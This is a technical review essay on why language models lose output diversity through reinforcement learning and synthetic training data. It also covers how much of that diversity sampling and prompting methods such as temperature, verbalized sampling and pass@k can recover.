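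Small transformers trained from scratch learned to write correct long answers, but their short answers remained guesses, because getting the result in a single step is very hard to learn from examples. At temperature 1, the models wrote long answers about as often as they appeared in the training data, as cross-entropy encourages. With 25% long answers in the data, a model was right 62.5% of the time, since its long answers were always correct and its short ones were correct half the time.

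Greedy decoding hid this ability when long answers made up less than about a third of the data, because the model's greedy answer was then a short guess. The threshold follows from the first two tokens. A long answer always starts by repeating the first bit, and a short answer does so half the time. If $p$ is the share of long answers, then $2p/(1+p)$ of the answers that start this way are long. Greedy decoding continues with a long answer only if this share exceeds one half, which requires $p>1/3$.

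RL can quickly raise a smaller share. In the simplest method tested, each round trains the model on those of its own answers that were correct. All the long answers pass this filter but only half of the short ones do, so the new share of long answers is

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The ratio of long to short answers doubles each round. A 25% share of long answers grows to 40%, 57%, 73% and then 84%, so it passes the threshold after one round, while a 1% share takes six. Tsilivis and colleagues proved matching results for a simplified linear model, in which the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of how rare the long answers are.

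RL can amplify a rare kind of answer only if the model has learned to produce it. In a second task, models multiplied numbers, with or without showing the working. In some settings, RL raised greedy accuracy from about zero to 100%. But when the numbers had seven digits and only 10% of the examples showed the working, none of three pretraining runs learned from the worked solutions, and RL could not help. The same paper tested Llama models, but varied their fine-tuning data rather than their pretraining data.

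RL makes the rare long answers common by replacing the short ones. For the model that starts with 25% long answers, the effective number of kinds of answer rises from 1.8 to 2 as the shares become equal, then falls towards 1. This loss of diversity does no harm when the short answers are guesses, but the same process can amplify any feature that correlates with higher reward, including formatting habits like those in *Echo Chamber*.

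### Training on text that models wrote

Training on synthetic text can also lead to model collapse, the gradual loss of variety over generations of models. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) summarizes early experiments in which researchers repeatedly fine-tuned models on their own output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that such models gradually became worse at predicting human text. Guo and colleagues (2024) found that variety in meaning declined less than variety in words and sentence structure.

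Schaffelder and Gatt tested whether training on answers from several models narrows a model's output less than training on answers from one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 chat models on answers to one set of questions. The answers came from people, a Llama model alone, or several models of similar size. They then measured the perplexity of the fine-tuned models' output under the original Llama model, reading lower perplexity as a sign of a narrower distribution. For the 8-billion-parameter version, average perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on Llama's answers, 1.38 after training on answers from several models, and 2.68 after training on human answers.

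Part of the difference comes from using Llama to measure it. The original model had a median perplexity of 2.60 on other models' text and 1.32 on its own, so output that merely resembles another model's would also score higher. A better sign is that the models trained on several sources were better at predicting new human answers than those trained on a single source.

This fits Karouzos and colleagues' suggestion that a broad mix of sources helped restore variety in Olmo 3. Unlike the Olmo 3 comparison, the experiment kept the questions the same. But it concerns fine-tuning, and its perplexity scores don't measure how much repeated answers to one question differ.

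### Mixing synthetic and web text

Developers usually combine synthetic text with text from people. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had a small model rewrite web pages in four formats. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models from scratch on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores (out of 100) on 12 benchmarks.

| Format of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web text |
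|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The web text alone scored 11.82, so each mixture did better than either of its components. The gain over rewritten text alone came mainly from tests of everyday language and common sense. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this gain to the richer language of web pages. In a further test, mixtures with 60% to 80% rewritten text gave the best results. These models went through only one generation of training on synthetic text, so the results don't show whether adding web text would prevent a decline over many generations.

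Models that write synthetic text have low output diversity, which can pass into the training data. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 maths problems from each of two 1.7-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. Of Qwen3's texts, 115 started with the same introduction, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. Qwen3 always included a full problem and solution, whereas SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher, averaging 16.55 across four formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen3's.

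Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than a consistent format. They may be right, but SmolLM2's fine-tuning had also included rewriting text. Across their wider set of tests, the correlation between rigid formatting and benchmark performance was only −0.29.

### Varied styles and longer training

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reports that variety becomes more important as training gets longer. The researchers work for DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. Their paper presents the company's BeyondWeb method, which rewrites web pages in many styles and formats. They trained one set of models on web text alone and four other sets on 60% web text and 40% synthetic text. The table shows average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

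| Synthetic text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-Synth, in several styles | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

The question-and-answer rewrites helped early in training, but their advantage over plain web text then levelled off, while BeyondWeb's kept growing. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model learns less and less from a single style but continues to benefit from varied styles.

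The experiment doesn't isolate variety, because the datasets also came from different source text. BeyondWeb started from carefully selected web pages, while the question-and-answer rewrites used lightly filtered ones. Cosmopedia was also too small for these runs, at about 27 billion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in total, which would have included about 15 passes through Cosmopedia. Repetition could therefore explain part of Cosmopedia's plateau. The paper describes Cosmopedia as having a fixed textbook style, but also says it contains blog posts and stories.

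BeyondWeb reports accuracy, but Maini and colleagues didn't sample several answers to the same prompt, so their results don't rule out that a model trained on varied styles would still give the same story every time.

### Repetition, filtering and deduplication

Repeating data can help or hurt, depending on what is repeated. Maini and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 46.2% with 20 billion different tokens of web text to 45.5% with 10 billion tokens seen twice. Zhao and colleagues repeated TinyGSM up to eight times, and accuracy on GSM8K after RL rose with each increase. Pass@64, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, also rose, but it improved during pretraining and not during RL. This rise doesn't show that the solutions became more varied.

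Filtering involves a similar trade-off between quality and range. Niklaus and colleagues found that training on web pages rated highly for educational value produced a score of 11.82, compared with 8.83 for pages with low ratings. But replacing half of the highly rated text with tutorials based on the low-rated pages raised the score to 12.99. Pages that a quality filter would normally discard can therefore be useful after rewriting. As in the repetition experiments, the scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether filtering makes a model's answers more alike.

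### K2-Horizon: varied data at a much larger scale

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. They range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, and four of them trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which were synthetic. The team hypothesizes that post-training works better when the base model can already produce a wider range of outputs, an idea close to coverage.

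The team found that a model repeatedly asked for a programming problem tends to write similar ones. To avoid this, the team built each prompt from randomly chosen attributes, which it calls "diversity knobs". A prompt for a programming task combined one of 1,304 algorithms and data structures with a difficulty level, one of 90 application areas, several other settings and a snippet of real code. Even without the snippets, about 66 billion combinations are possible. The team kept 259 million tasks, which could cover at most 0.4% of these combinations.

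A large number of combinations doesn't guarantee equally varied tasks. Even with these prompts, 73% of the tasks ended with "Good luck!", a phrase the team removed. Tasks based on the same algorithm shared only about 1% of their five-token sequences on average, but this measures wording, and two tasks could need the same solution even if one is about a hospital and the other about a warehouse.

Another 3.2 trillion tokens came from texts written by a model. For each of about 6 million questions, a search tool found eight web documents, and the model used them to write about 187 texts, such as legal memos, lesson plans and counterfactual arguments. To check the texts for repetition, the team divided their original size by their compressed size. Repetitive text gives a higher ratio because the compressor can replace repeated strings with short references.

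An earlier version of the process, without search or varied attributes, produced clearly more repetitive text by this measure. The final version came close to the pattern for natural web text and code. But compression can miss an idea repeated in different words, and this test measures the variety of the corpus, not of the model's answers. Most of the team's own synthetic text came from two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, so some of the models' shared habits may remain despite the varied prompts.

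The team left most of its synthetic maths and code unchecked, though it removed texts that broke off early or repeated themselves endlessly. It argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that discarding every such solution would make the data less diverse. It does not support this argument with a comparison to a corpus of checked solutions.

### Whether broader data prepares a model for RL

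The K2 team compared three mixes of pretraining data, but only for predicted accuracy. In models of 1.5 billion parameters, a mix with more examples in the style of fine-tuning data averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 36.6 for a mix with more web text. Extrapolating from small models, the team predicted that the order would reverse at 31 billion parameters, with 55.1 for the first mix and 57.4 for the second, and chose the web-heavy mix. The largest models used for the extrapolation had about a twentieth as many parameters as the target, and the comparison did not include RL.

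The report describes its pretraining data and RL but includes no ablation that tests the main hypothesis. Such a test would involve training matched models on broader and narrower data, then giving both the same post-training. The team has released its synthetic data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so others could more easily run a small version of this experiment.

*K2-Horizon* reports mixed results from RL. Training the 375-billion-parameter model on office tasks raised pass@1 from 73.3% to 89.3% and pass@32 from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain came from solving problems more reliably, but the model also solved some it had failed in all 32 attempts before training. The run included a bonus for high entropy, which may have helped preserve variety. The scores come from the RL training tasks themselves.

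When the team applied its maths RL recipe to a late mid-training checkpoint of the 0.9-billion-parameter model, entropy collapsed and performance fell. Maths performance improved again when the team alternated between maths and programming tasks. This model was much smaller than the others and had a different training schedule, so the failure doesn't refute the hypothesis. But it shows that the team's approach to data was not enough on its own to prevent a collapse, and that the choice of RL tasks can matter even when the base model stays the same.

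## What sampling can recover

A trained model that gives a narrow range of answers may still assign a small probability to the missing ones, or produce them readily when the prompt is different, so low diversity doesn't prove that training erased them. Users can test this without retraining the model, by changing the sampling settings or the prompt, or by sampling many more answers.

### Temperature acts on tokens, not ideas

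Suppose that after post-training, a model has a 96% probability of setting a story in a lighthouse, 3% in a village and 1% in a station. A higher temperature makes the two rare settings more likely, but where only one token makes sense, it also makes the other tokens more likely. At such a position, the sensible token might have a probability of 99%, with the remaining 1% split equally among 50,000 others.

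| Temperature | Lighthouse | Village | Station | Chance of nonsense where one token fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 63% |
| 2 | 78% | 14% | 8% | 96% |

Raising the temperature makes the text incoherent long before the story settings become equally likely. An equal split is the worst case, so real models stay coherent at somewhat higher temperatures. Top-p sampling at 0.95 and temperature 1 would remove the nonsense, but also every village and station. Changing an early token doesn't guarantee a different answer either, since text-davinci-002 usually returned to its standard ending even after someone changed the middle of its reply.

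Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analyzed this trade-off in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible as real text, and recall is the share of real text that the model covers. If $P$ is the distribution of the data and $Q$ the model's, recall at a tolerance $\lambda$ is

$$\beta_\lambda=\sum_y\min\big(P(y),\,Q(y)/\lambda\big)$$

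With $\lambda=0.1$, a kind of answer counts in full if the model gives it at least a tenth of its probability in the data. If the data has 70% lighthouses, 20% villages and 10% stations, and the model gives them 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, recall is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.91. Recall at low $\lambda$ is therefore closely related to the coverage profile.

As the temperature rises, the model approaches a uniform choice from its whole vocabulary, and both precision and recall fall towards the tiny share of token sequences that are valid text. Usually only a few tokens are plausible. Verine and colleagues estimated that 0.03% of the vocabulary carried 90% of the next token's probability in solutions to programming contests, and 3.9% in stories. They also proved for a simplified model that recall eventually falls as temperature rises if the model already fits the data well or the plausible tokens are a small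 part of the vocabulary.

Their experiments mostly agree. In a toy task with two-digit multiplications, recall rose and then dropped to zero as temperature increased. For stories and contest programs, recall rose little or not at all before falling. Lowering the temperature usually raised precision and reduced recall.

### Training a model to tolerate temperature changes

Verine and colleagues conclude that developers should train for recall and let users lower the temperature when they want precision. One of their losses, c-Div, multiplies each token's cross-entropy by $p^{1-\alpha}$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for the correct token. With $\alpha=1.4$, a token with probability 0.01 counts 6.3 times as much as in ordinary training, while one with probability 0.9 counts hardly more. A perfect fit to this loss would give the same distribution as ordinary training sampled at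 temperature 1.4, so any advantage over raising the temperature must come from the network's imperfect fit. Another loss, λ-PR, skips tokens that the model already predicts with more than a set probability.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on stories with these losses.

| Model and loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters, cross-entropy | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| OLMo, c-Div | 54.2 | 11.9 |
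| OLMo, λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, cross-entropy | 77.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.2, λ-PR | 59.9 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, cross-entropy | 83.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1, λ-PR | 57.1 | 26.9 |

Only OLMo with λ-PR gained recall with almost no loss of precision. Both Llama models gained more recall but lost a good deal of precision. For OLMo, MAUVE, which scores the overall overlap with human text, was highest with plain cross-entropy.

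The results on programs are weaker than they look, because Verine and colleagues define recall there as pass@100 minus pass@1, which can rise simply because single attempts get worse. On short maths programs, c-Div raised OLMo's recall from 36.6 to 46.1 but lowered its precision (pass@1) from 42.0 to 30.1, so pass@100, the sum of the two, fell from 78.6 to 76.2. With λ-PR, pass@100 fell to 54.5. The larger Llama model's pass@100 rose from 47.8 to 51.6 with c-Div. Training for recall can help, but not reliably, and the researchers found their losses less stable than cross-entropy.

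### Some current models have no temperature setting

Some of the strongest models barely let users adjust sampling. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, sells access to Anthropic's models, and its *Claude Fable 5* page says that temperature must be 1.0 or unset and top-p must be at least 0.99 or unset. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes Fable 5.1's programming interface as the same as Fable 5's, apart from a few listed changes. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many models, reports that Fable 5.1 returns an error for temperature or top-p values outside these limits. Anthropic's guide also rules out writing the first words of the model's answer for it, which would have been another way to steer it away from its usual answers.

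*Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, contains a user's table of the sampling settings that the GPT-5 series and earlier models accept. Reasoning models generally accept none, though GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when reasoning is off. Parikh's census showed that other services accept a temperature but ignore it. For users of many chatbots, changing the prompt is therefore the main remaining way to vary the output.

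### Asking for several answers at once

A model can avoid repeating an answer if its earlier answers are still in its context. Suppose the model above lists settings without repeats, and the relative probabilities of the remaining settings stay the same. After "lighthouse", it picks "village" 75% of the time and "station" 25%. Because it never repeats a setting, three answers cover all three. With separate requests, it would take about 100 tries on average to get "station".

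In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of the narrowing, ask the model for five answers, each with a probability. Some versions of the prompt also require every probability to be below 0.10. They argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, so asking for a joke gets one stale joke, while asking for a distribution of jokes gets a spread that resembles the pretraining data. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the averaged probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a public pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

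For poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced outputs with a mean embedding distance 1.6 to 2.1 times that of direct requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list gives 93% of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, so the request for probabilities seems to matter for stories.

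This variety can make generated training data more useful. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 maths questions and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Before fine-tuning, the smaller models averaged 32.8% accuracy on three maths benchmarks. Training on the repetitive questions produced by direct requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions from plain lists raised it to 34.3% and those from verbalized sampling to 36.1%.

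*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) disputes the need to ask for probabilities. It tested questions with many valid answers and measured what share of them a model gave in up to 50 tries. A plain request for all answers covered 89.8% with GPT-4o and 88.6% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The original verbalized sampling prompt, which puts the instruction in the system prompt, covered 68.6% with GPT-4o and 79.2% with Llama. When the researchers moved the request for probabilities to the user's prompt, coverage rose to 84.3% and 89.8%, respectively. The placement of the instruction made more difference than the request for probabilities. Asking for all the answers is therefore enough for short factual lists, and the case for verbalized sampling rests mainly on creative writing.

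Other prompts divide up the possible answers in advance. In a motivating example for *SimpleStrat*, a model playing rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. *SimpleStrat* samples from separate groups of answers, and it covered up to five times as many valid answers on a benchmark of questions like "Name a US state".

### The gap that remains

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 through post-training, and their results give the best estimate of how much diversity a prompt can recover. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 10.8% after preference tuning. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30%. After preference tuning, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests.

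More than half of the loss under direct requests was recoverable, at least by this measure. Preference tuning seems to have hidden variety rather than removed it, since the score with verbalized sampling barely changed at that stage. The remaining third is harder to interpret, because some of a base model's variety comes from incoherent text. But a gap remained in the stories of Springer and colleagues even when prompts asked for variety, and they argue that single-answer prompting therefore can't be the whole explanation.

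These methods also have practical drawbacks. Plain lists and basic verbalized sampling lowered the quality of the writing, though less in larger models, which also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Long lists can run out of new answers, and *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods built for a small set of answers start to repeat themselves well before someone on a long search has seen enough. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that changes to sampling and prompting were not enough to restore diversity in book reviews and code.

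### Asking for a different point of view

On contested questions, a user may want a view that the model doesn't offer by default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether a plain instruction can still bring it back. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such pairs of values, they trained some models to choose one side and others to choose the opposite side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also used preference tuning on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning (RL) on Llama.

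The experiments measured three things on questions held out from training: which side the model chose by default, whether it followed an instruction to answer from either side, and whether it could tell which option matched a described view. With SFT, models chose the trained side by default on nearly all questions after a small fraction of the first epoch. Their ability to answer from the other side when instructed fell more gradually, but it was near zero in the final Llama models. It declined more with longer training and with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

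When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed to recognize which option fitted the requested view, so most failures were not learned refusals. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the final Llama models on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, recognition and instruction-following both rose above 90%, while the default stayed largely as trained.

A few updates are unlikely to have taught the models collectivism from scratch, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights. Further training could recover it after prompting no longer worked. The researchers acknowledge that some of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. The other option also persisted longer in free-form answers than in multiple choice, and some models that no longer picked it could still argue for it in their own words.

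The training was deliberately one-sided, and no company trains an assistant this way. The prompts also described a view without giving sample answers, and including some might work better. Still, the experiment shows that giving a narrow range of answers by default is a separate problem from being unable to give others, and that strong enough training can cause both.

Dierking and colleagues propose to prevent the narrow default by penalizing the model during RL when its mix of views drifts from a chosen target. If $p$ is the share of a view under ordinary RL and $q$ is its target share, the best policy gives the view a share proportional to $p^{1-a}q^{a}$, where $a$ rises from 0 toward 1 as the penalty gets stronger. If ordinary RL gives two views shares of 95% and 5%, an even target with $a=0.5$ changes them to 81% and 19%. In two early tests, the method moved the mix of views on one value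 closer to its target while RL rewarded a different value. But the practical version measures the mix across many prompts, so a model could meet the target and still give the same view every time someone repeats a question.

### Reweighting answers already drawn

Wu and Farnia redistribute probability among continuations that the model has already produced. They draw ten for each prefix and start by giving each a weight of one tenth. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the conditional entropy while keeping the whole set close to the original samples. Each prefix keeps the same total weight, so variety can't come from favouring unusual prefixes. Someone who needs a single continuation can draw it according to the new weights.

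| Model | Effective number, before | After | Effective number with less weight on rare kinds, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 366 | 377 | 241 | 285 |
| Pythia | 372 | 383 | 236 | 285 |
| GPT-Neo | 341 | 354 | 246 | 296 |

Reweighting raised the usual effective number by only 3% to 4%, but it raised the version that mostly reflects common kinds by 18% to 21%. This would be expected if reweighting evens out the common continuations but adds few rare ones. OLMo scored 366 before reweighting, above the 339 that its training text scored in the main comparison, so the scales differ and the gains don't show how much of the shortfall was closed. The shortfall also appears with longer continuations. With 8-token prefixes and 64-token continuations, OLMo's unmodified samples scored 541 and the training text scored 576.

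Reweighting can't use an answer that isn't among the candidates, and an idea with a probability of 1% has less than a 10% chance of appearing in ten samples. But reweighting avoids the main fault of raising the temperature, which is that it makes nonsense tokens more likely. Wu and Farnia report that raising the temperature until the entropy matches is not an adequate substitute.

### Base models that overtake their RL versions

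When answers can be checked, one option is to sample many and keep any that are correct. RL makes a model far better at solving problems in one attempt, but the model may then almost never solve some problems that the base model solved occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@k before and after RL, with $k$ up to 1,024.

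The two curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of attempts. After RL, the model solves 70 of them on 60% of attempts and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, RL raises accuracy from 5% to 42%. With 24 or more attempts, the base model solves more of the problems, and with 128 it solves nearly all of them, while the RL model still solves only 70%.

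In the maths tests, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama with versions that other groups had trained directly from them by RL. The base and RL models received the same prompt, without examples, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. On all six benchmarks, the RL models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two RL models trained with other recipes started nearly 30 points ahead on competition problems but also lost their lead. Results were similar for programming and for maths problems with images, though the starting models in those tests had already been fine-tuned.

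Yue and colleagues also ran RL themselves. Over one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point. They also raised the RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which helped slightly but didn't close the gap.

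### Lucky guesses and longer training

Wrong reasoning can still produce the right answer, and more attempts make a lucky guess more likely. This matters most for AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform random guessing would find the right answer within 1,024 tries 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time.

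| Benchmark | Model | Problems with at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 24 of 25 |
| GSM8K | After RL | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | Base | 5 of 6 (1 unclear case left out) |
| AIME 2024 | After RL | 4 of 6 |

Guessing doesn't explain most of these successes, and it explains even less in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. But the AIME check covers very few problems, and it counts a problem if even one solution is sound, though many others may have reached the right answer by luck. It is therefore more certain that the base model leads on such benchmarks than by how much.

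Another objection is that the RL runs were too short or too narrow to teach anything new. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. In their own run, pass@256 fell as training went on, which suggests they would not, but that run used only 2,000 problems. In the largest K2-Horizon model, by contrast, pass@32 rose during RL, though only on the tasks it was training on.

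*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 over Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve, adds teacher guidance on them, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions raises the whole pass@k curve, so this result doesn't show that RL alone goes beyond the base model. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the dataset of that name, changes the model before RL so that developers can elicit several kinds of correct solution on demand. It reports that this preserved diversity during RL on maths and code, whereas diversity collapsed when RL started from a standard SFT model.

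As of late 2026, the crossover is well supported for ordinary RL recipes on models of moderate size. The stronger claim that RL can never take a model past its base is not well supported. A model that fails a problem 256 times may also still be able to solve it. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

### Hidden answers and lost ones

Whether repeated sampling can recover a missing answer in practice depends on how many samples it takes and how easily someone can recognize the answer. An answer with a probability of 1% takes about 300 samples to appear with 95% confidence, and one at 0.01% takes about 30,000. A computer can test 300 programs, but nobody will read 300 stories to find one that differs from the rest. Repeated sampling is therefore a realistic remedy for code and maths, but a poor one for the open-ended tasks where sameness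 is most noticeable.

For those tasks, the diversity that can be recovered is mainly diversity that is missing under some prompts but not others. If a model always tells the same joke but can list five others when asked, a user loses little by asking for the list. Evidence from Tülu suggests that much of the narrowing from preference tuning depends on the prompt in this way. Other narrowing appears under every prompt researchers have tried, as with the stories in Springer and colleagues' study, or persists on many tasks after Olmo 3's reasoning step is removed.

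Sampling cannot fill some gaps in diversity, so developers have to prevent them during training. These gaps include problems that the model now almost never answers correctly, views it can no longer adopt on request, and ideas that even the base model hardly ever produced. Some of the best sampling methods also depend on earlier training choices. Random prefixes increased variety in toy tasks, but mostly in models that had trained with them, and the tagged models of Springer and colleagues needed tags in pretraining for the full gain.
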